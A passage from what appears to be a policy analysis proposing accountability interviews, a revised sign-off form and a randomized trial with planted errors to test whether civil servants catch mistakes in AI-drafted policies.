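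Defensiveness is harder to avoid, because the interview comes after she has signed, when people tend to defend what they have done. The interview probably won't improve her thinking about that policy. Any benefit would come from her expecting an interview while she reads the next one. Her form may help a little, since it already lists what she didn't check, and she can defend it without pretending to be certain. The department should also let the interviewers send a policy back for correction without her agreement.

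The interviews don't delay publication, but the extra reading does, and some officials may become too cautious to approve anything. Tetlock told Beck that answering to too many audiences can cause "analysis paralysis", so the interviews should replace an existing layer of approval where possible. In an emergency, the official could publish with a long list of unchecked parts and check them within a week. If a decision would be hard to reverse, the interview should take place before publication.

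### A trial the department could run

The email, the list of questions and the form could all start next month, because they require almost nothing except the official's time, but the interviews need trained questioners. The department could test all four together with 200 officials, each reviewing six AI drafts over six months. Researchers would plant two errors in each draft, one that makes the recommendation look better and one that makes it look worse, and remove them before publication.

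A random half of the officials would use the list and the new form, and the other half would use the usual signature page. A random half of each group would also receive the email about interviews. For each part of the procedure, the trial would compare 100 officials with 100 others. If each official's results on different errors are moderately correlated (0.2), the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors found from 40% to 50%. It would need to be larger if colleagues in the same office had to be assigned to the same condition to stop them from sharing information.

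The department would also count the correct statements that officials wrongly changed, the sources they opened, the hours they spent and the policies they refused to sign. Asking officials whether the interviews made them more careful wouldn't be enough, because the Utah interviews were a great success by that measure but exam scores hardly changed.

The last two drafts matter more than the first two. Spatola reports research in which people who had come to rely on an AI system's direct answers became worse at noticing even its obvious errors. He recommends testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after repeated exposure. The interviews also have to take place, because officials would notice over six months if nobody ever called.

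If the new form works, the department might want to know which part of it helps. It could adapt the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026), in which 65 students accepted or rejected each of eight AI writing suggestions and gave a reason every time, while another 65 did so without giving reasons. The department could ask some officials to approve each part of a policy separately, and others to do the same and write down what they checked. If both groups find the same number of errors, the department can drop the written notes.

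The department should judge the interviews by the same test. If officials who expect an interview open more files and give better explanations but find no more errors, the department should stop the interviews. It could use the £18,000 to have someone attach the finance note to every draft.
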